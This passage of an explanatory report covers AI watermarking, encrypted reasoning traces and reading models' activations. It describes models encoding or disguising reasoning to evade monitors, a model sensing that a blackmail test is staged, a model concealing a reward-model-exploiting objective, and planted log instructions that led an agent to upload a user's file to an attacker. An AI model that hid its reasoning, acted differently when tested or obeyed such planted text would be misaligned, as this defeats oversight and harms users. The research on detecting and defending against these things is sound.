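The two tests used different models, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Even so, 200 tokens give a detector little evidence of a watermark that doesn't reduce text quality. The drafters of the EU's code of practice discussed the same threshold with AI companies. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking would reduce quality only in texts shorter than that, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

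Many users objected that watermarks would spoil the code Claude writes. In the tests by Nemecek and colleagues, Gemma's programs were as likely to work with the watermark as without it, while Llama's success rate fell from 64% to 61%. Detection was a larger problem, since the detector did barely better than guessing. A model has so little choice when writing code that more than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

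A watermark that outsiders can check but not forge is harder still to build. One such design writes a digital signature into the text, which takes about 1,000 tokens. In *VOW*'s tests, this design cut a small model's score on school maths problems from 81% to 1%.

### How much rewriting removes

The largest of these tests, WaterPark (2025), tried 12 kinds of attack on 10 text watermarks. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report that moderate paraphrasing cut the detection rate for SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%. After a single paraphrase by ChatGPT, detectors identified fewer than 30% of the texts for every watermark.

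Tamim and Khan ran their own smaller test with three watermarks. Paraphrasing texts that the detectors had recognised removed the mark in 199 of 200 cases. This result isn't decisive, because the 200 paraphrases came from at most 20 original texts. The detectors had also missed 70% to 83% of the watermarked texts before anyone changed them, so these watermarks were unusually weak.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark on two models and had a third model paraphrase their output. Detection fell to 35% for one model and 57% for the other, with false alarms on at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had no watermark. Nearly all the results in these studies agree in direction, but the figures vary too much to predict how well a particular watermark will survive. Harel-Canada and colleagues found low removal rates partly because their test was stricter and required an automatic judge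 to approve the quality of the changes. Two of the three watermarks they tested also took meaning into account to help them survive paraphrasing.

*SemTrace* (2026) describes another way to use meaning, in which some methods use the key to prefer certain regions of meaning and the model rewrites each sentence until it falls into one of them. A faithful paraphrase will often stay in the same region, so the watermark survives. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because their attacker is free to change the meaning. Designers of word-based watermarks mostly accept the limit. *CORE-BREW* (2026), for example, is designed to survive moderate editing, but concedes that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most marks of this kind, including its own.

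### Watermarks in images

An image has far more room for a watermark than a text does. A million-pixel picture contains three million colour values, and viewers won't notice tiny changes to many of them. A program can therefore add the watermark after the picture is finished. Google's *SynthID-Image* (2025) works this way, so it can mark pictures from any model.

Image watermarks can often survive compression, but they may not survive an AI model redrawing the whole picture so that it looks almost the same. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, warns that surviving compression, editing and redrawing are separate properties. It lists some good results for new designs. GenPTW, which hides 64 bits in a picture, scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 after four kinds of AI editing, including redrawing. PECCAVI had a detection probability of 0.85 to 0.90 in tests that included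 a visual form of paraphrasing.

Some of the figures in the review come from the designs' original tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the watermarks hold up against an opponent who adapts to them. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that redrawing an image with AI can remove invisible watermarks that work by slightly altering pixels, and several later experiments in which AI editing severely weakened detection. Newer designs build the watermark into the process that generates the image, which may help. Zhang and colleagues' argument also applies to images, so these designs can make removal harder but probably can't make it impossible.

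### What a watermark is still good for

Most people who copy text from a chatbot don't rewrite it, so a watermark can reveal the copying. AI companies can also use watermarks to keep their models' old output out of new training data. Zhang and colleagues accept both uses for what they call weak watermarks, which only have to survive a limited set of changes.

A watermark also has an advantage over ordinary AI detection software, which looks for phrasing typical of AI and may wrongly flag the work of people who write in a second language. A watermark's false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the company sets, but the rate still needs checking. In *VOW*'s tests, one detector produced 136 false alarms in a million unmarked texts, when it should have produced 10.

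A positive result doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Anthropic says its detector can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who has Claude tidy up a release could therefore mark it as AI output. A missing mark proves even less, since the author may have used another company's model or run an open model with the watermark switched off.

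Signed provenance records label a file openly. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use, the software that makes a file attaches a note about where the file came from and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and changing the signed content breaks it, so a valid record is strong evidence of the file's origin. But the record is separate from the image itself, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting, re-saving or taking a screenshot of a file can remove it. A missing record therefore doesn't show where a picture came from.

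Providers can also log everything their models write and search the log for a match to a given text. This needs no watermark, and a search for similar meaning could also find some paraphrases. Dathathri and colleagues object that providers would have to store every conversation, which is bad for privacy, and coordinate with each other.

Watermarks could compromise privacy, because a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key matches the watermark. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could tell whether a company was assigning keys this way, so they want independent auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys.

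### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video so that others can detect that the content is artificial. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Other parts of Article 50 require people and companies that publish deepfakes to label them.

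Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) note in *Watermarking* that the Act requires marks to be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the cost, the type of content and the state of the art. A watermark that disappears after a thorough rewrite may therefore still comply. The Act also exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

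About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one way to comply. By early December, Anthropic had listed text watermarks for Claude models going back to Opus 3. It warned that some older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings.

Signatories also have to provide detectors, but Anthropic's text detector is still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other groups can apply to use it. Ball (2026) complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people who see marked content can't check it. Anthropic's checker for signed records in files is free for anyone to use.

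California's SB 942, whose start a 2025 amendment moved to 2 August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. The disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The law doesn't cover text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, do cover text. They require visible labels on some AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata, but only encourage watermarks.

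## Reasoning that models or their providers keep hidden

Most leading AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can show how a model reached its answer and what it considered but left out. Users rarely see all of it, usually because the company that runs the model withholds a readable trace. A model could also write a trace that nobody can read, or one that seems to be about something else.

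Suppose someone asks a model what the shop in the earlier example charges to deliver a 30-euro order weighing 2 kg.

| Kind of trace | What the model writes | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | "30 is less than 50, so delivery isn't free. 4.95 + 1.6 = 6.55, which rounds up to 7." | A short summary, or nothing |
| Unreadable | "30 vf yrff guna 50, fb qryvirel vfa'g serr..." | Gibberish, even with access to the trace |
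| Disguised | A paragraph about dinner that somehow keeps track of the sum | A paragraph about dinner |

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes hiding a message, which only requires a model to encode something it already knows, from disguising its reasoning, which requires it to work out the answer within the disguised text. A readable reasoning trace with no hidden message can also be misleading, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that led to its answer.

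### Why companies withhold readable traces

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it decided to show users a summary of the model's reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the company might want to monitor traces for signs that a model is manipulating a user, which works only if the model writes freely. A model trained to keep its traces polite and within the rules might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. But without that training, a trace may contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to read. The company admitted that its decision had disadvantages, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

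Competitors can use a strong model's output to train their own models, which is called distillation. A reasoning trace is especially useful for this because it shows how to work through a problem, not just the answer. According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), Anthropic accused several competing labs in February 2026 of distilling its models on a large scale. Anthropic also argues that a model trained this way can gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards.

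Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for developers, says that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but most of the recent Claude models omit it by default. Customers pay for all the reasoning tokens, including those they can't see.

### Why customers hold reasoning they can't read

Companies that build products on these models usually connect their software to them through an API. The provider often stores nothing between requests, so the customer's program sends the whole conversation each time. The model also needs its earlier reasoning, for example to continue after searching a database, so the provider sends that reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's program returns it unchanged with the next request.

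OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning for customers who don't want it to keep their data. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini.

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across these encrypted blocks in May 2026 and spent a weekend studying them, as he describes in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* on his blog Cryptography Engineering. He couldn't read or alter the blocks, but he concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic probably each used a single key to protect all their customers' reasoning.

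He also found that the blocks leaked information through their size, since encryption doesn't hide a text's length. In his tests, the amount of reasoning revealed a secret the model had been told not to disclose, and the response time gave a very similar signal. Better encryption won't fix this, because the leak comes from how much work the model does.

OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce his results. Anthropic saw no security problem, but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green thought that was reasonable, but still advised both companies to manage their keys better, arguing that if they think reasoning state is worth encrypting, they should encrypt it properly.

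### The credentials in public logs

In August, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that they had recovered readable reasoning from encrypted blocks produced by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. They did this without breaking the cipher.

People who use AI agents often publish logs of their sessions, which can include encrypted blocks that they can't read themselves. The team collected 6,708 public sessions and recovered 315,320 pieces of reasoning from them. These contained 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Much of the personal information belonged to invented people in tests of agents, but real users' sessions contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

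Of the 704 sensitive items the team found in real users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the conversation. The other 64 were only in the encrypted reasoning, so someone who carefully checked the log before publishing it would have missed them. Requests to clean up a session were a recurring cause, because the model listed the secrets in its reasoning while working out what to remove.

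The recovered text was probably close to the original. Providers report how many reasoning tokens they charge for, and by that count the median recovered trace was as long as the original for all three companies. But Panfilov and colleagues couldn't compare the wording because they didn't have the original traces.

The team also showed that hidden reasoning sometimes contained harmful details that the model had left out of a safe answer. A log from a stranger could also carry hidden instructions, and in one test these led an agent to upload a user's file to an attacker's server.

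### A lock that the provider has to open

A provider has to decrypt a model's encrypted reasoning whenever a conversation continues, because the model can't build on reasoning it can't read. Someone who can get the provider's system to decrypt a block of it for them doesn't need the key. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden", even now that the providers have fixed the flaw.

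Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, called the research interesting and reprinted its abstract without further comment. One of his readers wrote that the providers "do not even understand the basics of how to use encryption". That's a reasonable complaint about how the companies controlled the use of their keys, but not about the cipher, which wasn't broken.

All three providers acknowledged the August report, and the team's attacks then stopped working. The main change was to check more strictly where a block came from. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the most detail:

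- The system checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are the same as when Claude produced the reasoning. This applies to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. For four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.
- For four recent models, a block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account.
- Anthropic also limits which of its other models can use a block.

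These checks inconvenience some legitimate developers, such as those whose programs shorten long conversations by rewriting earlier parts. Anthropic says it made the first change mainly to prevent distillation, but that tying blocks to accounts also protects private information in shared logs. On its developer page about preserved thinking, Anthropic warns that developers who delete a secret from the visible conversation must also delete every block of reasoning after the point where the secret first appeared.

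Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could store reasoning on their own servers and give the customer only a random reference number, instead of sending out the reasoning in encrypted form. They note that this would need more storage and complicate the API. It would also be awkward for customers who don't want the provider to keep their data.

None of these changes can retract a log that someone has already copied. People who published logs with the reasoning blocks still in them should assume any secrets the agent handled are exposed and replace the passwords and keys.

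Withholding traces also makes the models harder to study. Panfilov and colleagues note that most outside safety researchers lack access to the leading models' reasoning, and they leave open whether companies should encrypt it at all. OpenAI's argument about monitoring is a good reason not to train a model to write traces that please its readers, but a weaker reason to keep traces from independent researchers, who could read them without OpenAI changing how it trains the model.

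### Rebuilding reasoning from answers

Even if nobody can decrypt a model's reasoning trace, a competitor may be able to copy some of the model's reasoning ability from the answers and summaries it shows. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used the readable traces of open models to train a model to write a detailed trace from a question to a known answer. They then had it write traces to fit answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model that hides its reasoning, and used those traces to train smaller models.

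The table shows how this affected Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two tests. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong open model, and the "weak model" is a much smaller one trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| What Qwen was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
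| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Rebuilt traces, using the weak model as the example | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Rebuilt traces, using DeepSeek-R1 as the example | 76.0% | 43.7% |

The results with the weak model are the best evidence that the method copies something from GPT-5.4 mini. The weak model's own traces made Qwen worse, but the rebuilt traces made it slightly better than it was at the start, so the improvement probably came from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries.

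The results with DeepSeek-R1 are less worrying for companies that hide their traces. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, and its traces, which are free to use, gave Qwen the same score on JEEBench as the rebuilt traces did. Rebuilt traces also didn't improve Qwen's score on programming problems. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov expect the method to help most when the hidden model is much stronger than any open one. Companies care most about that case, but the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini doesn't test it well.

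A rebuilt trace can be useful for training even if it differs from what the model actually wrote. R1's real traces are public, so the rebuilt ones could be compared with them. Using the weak model as the example, the rebuilt traces were on average 81% as long as the real ones and scored 53 out of 100 for shared words. Some overlap is expected because any two solutions to the same problem will share many words, and a model without special training scored 35 on the same measure. On a measure that also considers word order, the rebuilt traces scored 25.

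The rebuilding model already has the answer, so it tends to write reasoning that leads neatly to it, while real traces include detours and dead ends. In some of the tests with R1, small models learned more from rebuilt traces than from real ones. The researchers think this is because the rebuilt traces were cleaner.

But someone monitoring a model may care most about the ideas it considered and rejected. Suppose a model considers cheating on a test but then solves the problem honestly. The answer contains no sign that it considered cheating, so a trace rebuilt from the answer will probably leave that out. A rebuilt trace is like the plausible source code that a model writes from a stripped binary, except that nobody outside the company has an original to check it against. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov acknowledge that they can't tell whether their traces match GPT-5.4 mini's real ones, but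 they argue that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy the model's abilities.

### Reading a model that reasons in ROT13

A company with full access to a trace might still be unable to read it. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested whether they could decode such a trace from the model's internal activations.

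The researchers needed a model with unreadable reasoning that they could still decode and check. They took an open model with 70 billion parameters, collected its answers to ordinary questions, and converted the reasoning to ROT13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. They then trained the model on about 85,500 of these examples, and it learned to reason in ROT13 and answer in English. Training was necessary because the open models they tried couldn't reason in ROT13 when asked to, even to find the capital of Hawaii.

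They tested the model on 50 multi-step questions. One asked for the capital of the state in which the first American woman in space was born. To answer, the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. It named the right person in its encoded reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

ROT13 is easy to decode, but Fang and Marks wanted a method that would work without knowing the code. They used the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model processes text in layers, and this one has 80. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations and passes them to the next. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a score, or logit, for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies that final conversion to an earlier layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, it computes

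$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, $W$ is the table of numbers that turns activations into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

In ROT13, "California" is "Pnyvsbeavn". When the model was about to write a word like this, its middle and later layers often favoured the English word, with the best match at around layer 58. The model seems to have represented the word in English first and converted it to ROT13 only near its final layers. Earlier research found something similar in multilingual models, whose middle layers tend to represent meaning in the model's strongest language.

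The logit lens produces a list of words and fragments, not a readable text. Fang and Marks turned it into one automatically:

1. For each token in the encoded trace, take the token that layer 58 favours.
2. Remove repeated words and any tokens that score too low.
3. Have a small language model turn what is left into a fluent paragraph.

A larger model then compared each paragraph with the real reasoning, decoded from ROT13. Paragraphs based on layer 58 scored much higher than those based on layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but removing the low-scoring tokens helped significantly. Fang and Marks conclude that the method recovers much of the reasoning.

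The fluent paragraph may not be fully reliable, because a language model can add things that weren't there when it fills gaps in a list of words. Gemini made this kind of mistake when it corrected misspelled hidden messages. Anyone using the method on a real model should keep the raw word list and check important claims against it.

The main limit, which Fang and Marks acknowledge, is that every ROT13 word has exactly one English equivalent, so there is an obvious English word for the middle layers to represent. Their training method may also have made the task easier. The model learned from translations of its own English reasoning and changed relatively little, so it was likely to keep reasoning in English internally.

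A model that developed its own code might be much harder to read. Fang and Marks think this would most likely happen through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and gets rewarded for good ones. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing keeps the reasoning readable. A single invented symbol could then stand for a whole step of an argument, with no English word for the logit lens to find. Other methods train a separate model to describe activations, which may help, but they too need access to the model's internals, which API customers don't have.

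### How readable real traces are

Some real reasoning traces already show signs of drifting away from ordinary English. Fang and Marks cite a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that GPT-5's traces sometimes included words like "marinade" for no clear reason.

In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from the leading companies' models, giving outsiders an unusual chance to compare them. Hard-to-read reasoning appeared more common in GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, than in Claude or Gemini. In one example, GPT-5 wrote "We need need comply" and continued in phrases that left out most of the small words. The team doesn't say how often this happened, and some of the oddities could be errors in the recovery.

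Reasoning written in shorthand can still be readable. Kimi K3, an open model whose traces anyone can read, began its reasoning on one physics problem with "We need hard-core bosons ring, 4 particles 7 sites," which a physicist can follow. Abbreviations like these save tokens, and a monitor can probably learn to read them. Ordinary words that a model uses in its own private sense are a bigger problem, because a reader may not notice that they are missing something.

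Experiments suggest that most models aren't good at making their reasoning unreadable when asked. Schulz and colleagues switched off normal reasoning in eight models and gave them a puzzle about tracking a ball as it moves between cups. Only GPT-5.5 solved it more often when it could write its working in an unreadable form than when it had to answer immediately. OpenAI also found in 2026 that leading models have little control over what they write in their reasoning traces. It considers this good news, because such models may also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but further training and longer reasoning reduced it.

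Training can change this, however. Schulz and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models learned to encode their reasoning after researchers penalised them for reasoning that a monitor flagged. This supports OpenAI's 2024 argument against using training to shape reasoning traces, because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to write them in a form the monitor can't read.

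### Reasoning disguised as something else

Unreadable text at least alerts a monitor that something is wrong, while disguised reasoning does not. Some tasks take so many steps that a model can't do them without writing the steps down, so if a trace contains nothing about such a task, the model probably isn't working on it. This is one of the better arguments for reading traces, and disguised reasoning would undermine it because the steps could be in the trace but look like something else.

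Schulz and colleagues found that models had much more difficulty learning to disguise their reasoning than learning to pass hidden messages, although they could do it when the visible task made hiding information especially convenient. Nobody has observed disguised reasoning in a released model. It may be hard to learn, or models may have too little control over their reasoning traces. Current training may also rarely reward hiding reasoning, in which case the lack of examples is weak evidence of what models would do if training did reward it.

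## Reading hidden knowledge from a model's activations

A model's activations may represent things it never writes, even in its reasoning trace. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from a safety test of Claude Opus 4.6. In a simulated company, the model learned that an engineer was about to retire it and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But a description generated from its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the description is accurate, the test is weaker evidence of what the model would do in a real company.

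The logit lens, which Fang and Marks used on reasoning in ROT13, turns activations into a list of likely words. Two newer methods turn activations into sentences.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the target, the model they wanted to study. It works like this:

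1. Run the target on some text and copy its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Give the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder for each copied activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add the copied activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
4. Let the oracle write an answer.

In the third step, the software scales each copied activation $v$ to the same length as the oracle's own activation $h$:

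$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle never receives the target's text.

The oracle is trained to give the known answers to about a million questions. Some are about instructions the target received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the copied activations. Any text can supply questions of this last kind.

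### Natural language autoencoders

Someone using an oracle has to think of the right question. A natural language autoencoder simply describes an activation, and its main training needs no known answers. It consists of two networks made from copies of the target:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
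2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation $R(z)$.
3. The closer this is to the original activation, the higher the reward:

$$r = -\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that scored best. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the descriptions. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on text summaries written by another model. The rebuilt activations then captured 30–40% of the variation between activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

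The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "Tuesday" for Wednesday and "Wednesday" for Tuesday, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The score would be the same, but a person reading the description would get the day wrong. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule this out.

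Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of networks consistently developed private codes in an artificial test, but a released verbalizer passed the paper's check. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two released autoencoders.

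### Models trained to keep a secret

In secret-word tests, researchers train a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues tried an oracle on 20 such models, using activations from prompts that had failed to make them reveal the word. Although the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

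In another test, the target received an extra instruction in Base64, which it had learned to follow without revealing. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Across three kinds of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's text on two, but did worse on the third.

Autoencoders can also find secret words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt through a secret-keeping model and the original model it came from, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the secret-keeping model didn't have to write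 anything.

They had first tested whether an autoencoder could describe the result of such arithmetic, using analogies like "king − man + woman", which should give "queen". At the best token position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A language model that reads a target model's activations can answer correctly without revealing anything new about the target. It has its own knowledge, and it may be able to recover the target's text from the activations and answer from that.

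*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that both problems are real. It tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared them with an ordinary copy of the same model that was given the text instead of the activations. With Llama, the better method and the text-only copy both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the text-only copy did better, at 68% against 61%. Success on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the activations revealed anything beyond the text.

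The team then invented people with fictional countries, foods and games, and trained a target on their biographies. Readers that hadn't seen the biographies got every question wrong. Next, the team trained the reader on such biographies and used a target that hadn't been trained on them. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the topic. It did about as well, between 15% and 33%, when the target had been trained on the biographies too, so its success didn't depend on what the target had learned. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

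Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with 100 invented people and their newer oracles. The target was given only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food. The oracle was built from the original model, which had no information about these people. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles can therefore read some of the target's knowledge, but probably not much of it, since the targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly.

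In March 2026, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reported tests of the published oracles. In one test, about half the answers were too vague to be useful. Another test used maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary measurement. Phrases such as "That means we only need to" appeared in solutions to both the complete and the incomplete problems. A good oracle should have told these cases apart, because the target's situation differed even though the words were the same, but the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

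They also asked an oracle whether the Chinese model Qwen was hiding information about topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The oracle answered yes, but it was itself a copy of Qwen and had learned about the massacre in training. It sometimes revealed more when it received no activations.

### Better oracles and better tests

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues replied in June that some of the poor results came from the scoring (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). In one yes-or-no test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But when a case where "yes" was correct was compared with one where "no" was correct, the oracle gave "yes" a higher probability in the "yes" case 83% of the time.

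The team also wrote new training questions about the next step in a target's reasoning, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the preceding text alone. These questions, together with other changes, raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The new oracle was less vague and invented fewer details, though it still did so often.

Asking the same question several times is an easy way to catch many of the errors. In a secret-word test, single answers were right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept a word only if at least eight of the answers matched, 94% of the kept words were right, but they had an answer for only 19% of the cases. That could suit an investigator who has many chances to find a secret and wants to avoid false leads.

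### Blind spots

In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva reported in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that an oracle becomes worse at reading a secret if it trains on activations from the model that keeps it. They trained versions of a small Qwen model to keep one of five secret words, then trained oracles on each version's activations. The table shows how often the oracles named the word for models that gave hints freely and had been fine-tuned only on the game.

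| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

Models trained to refuse questions about the word were harder for every oracle to read, and the differences were smaller for these models. Simple classifiers could still find the word in the oracle's activations, so the information reached the oracle but didn't appear in its answer. One plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret, because it was present throughout training and so never helped tell one answer from another.

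This is a problem for auditors who don't have a clean earlier version of a model, for example because the unwanted behaviour arose early in training. But a reader made from the model being audited doesn't always have a blind spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made an autoencoder from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. This version was trained on false documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit those biases and conceal this.

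The autoencoder sometimes named the Oxford study, although the study wasn't mentioned in the autoencoder's training text. AI agents that used the autoencoder could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the model's training data. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model, so it may have used what that copy had already learned about the study. This weakens the evidence that it read the activations, but matters less to an auditor who only wants to uncover the objective.

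### What a text reveals about its author

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for knowledge that nobody had planted. A model that predicts the next word can benefit from working out who wrote a text, but its training as an assistant may not teach it to report this. They used three collections of writing and removed texts that gave the answer away:

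- 901 blog posts, by authors in three age groups
- 996 prose excerpts, from three periods between 1700 and 1920
- 849 English essays, by writers with nine native languages

Researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period when the text was written, wording the question in 32 ways. They gave the model either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of the model's own activations at four to eight random points in the text. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

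This partly answers the objection that a reader only recovers the text, because the same model did worse when it was given the text. But the verbalizer had extra training, so it may have learned to draw conclusions that the original Qwen didn't. The advantage may also be limited to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, so Bazzani and Mossing recommend choosing other attributes to test strong models.

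Longer training also didn't always help. Scores for historical period rose during the first 100 rounds and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The details that help rebuild an activation aren't necessarily the ones an investigator wants.

### Comparing a reader with the transcript

An investigator usually has the target model's transcript, so a method for reading activations is useful only if it reveals something the transcript doesn't. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on unexpected behaviour, mostly from real users' conversations. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

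Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether changes like this would alter the target's behaviour. It did no better with an oracle or an autoencoder than with the transcript alone, and neither did GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools sometimes helped the models, but they also misled them. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

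Denamganaï had a language model pick the true account of a conversation from several similar but false ones. Scores were scaled so that 0% means no better than with the wrong evidence and 100% means perfect. The model scored 12% for one target and about 25% for another when it read an autoencoder's descriptions, and between 92% and 100% when it read the transcript.

That comparison favours the transcript, because an activation can't contain more about a conversation than the conversation does. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint had caused the target's answer, which the transcript didn't settle. A simple classifier could find this in the activations. But the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and models that read them recovered little of the information.

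The evidence that reading activations works is therefore strongest for secrets that researchers have planted in a model and that the transcript doesn't reveal. There is much less evidence that it helps explain ordinary behaviour.

### Checking a fluent description

Descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, an autoencoder's description included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. But they could check only the claims about the text, not those about what the model was thinking.

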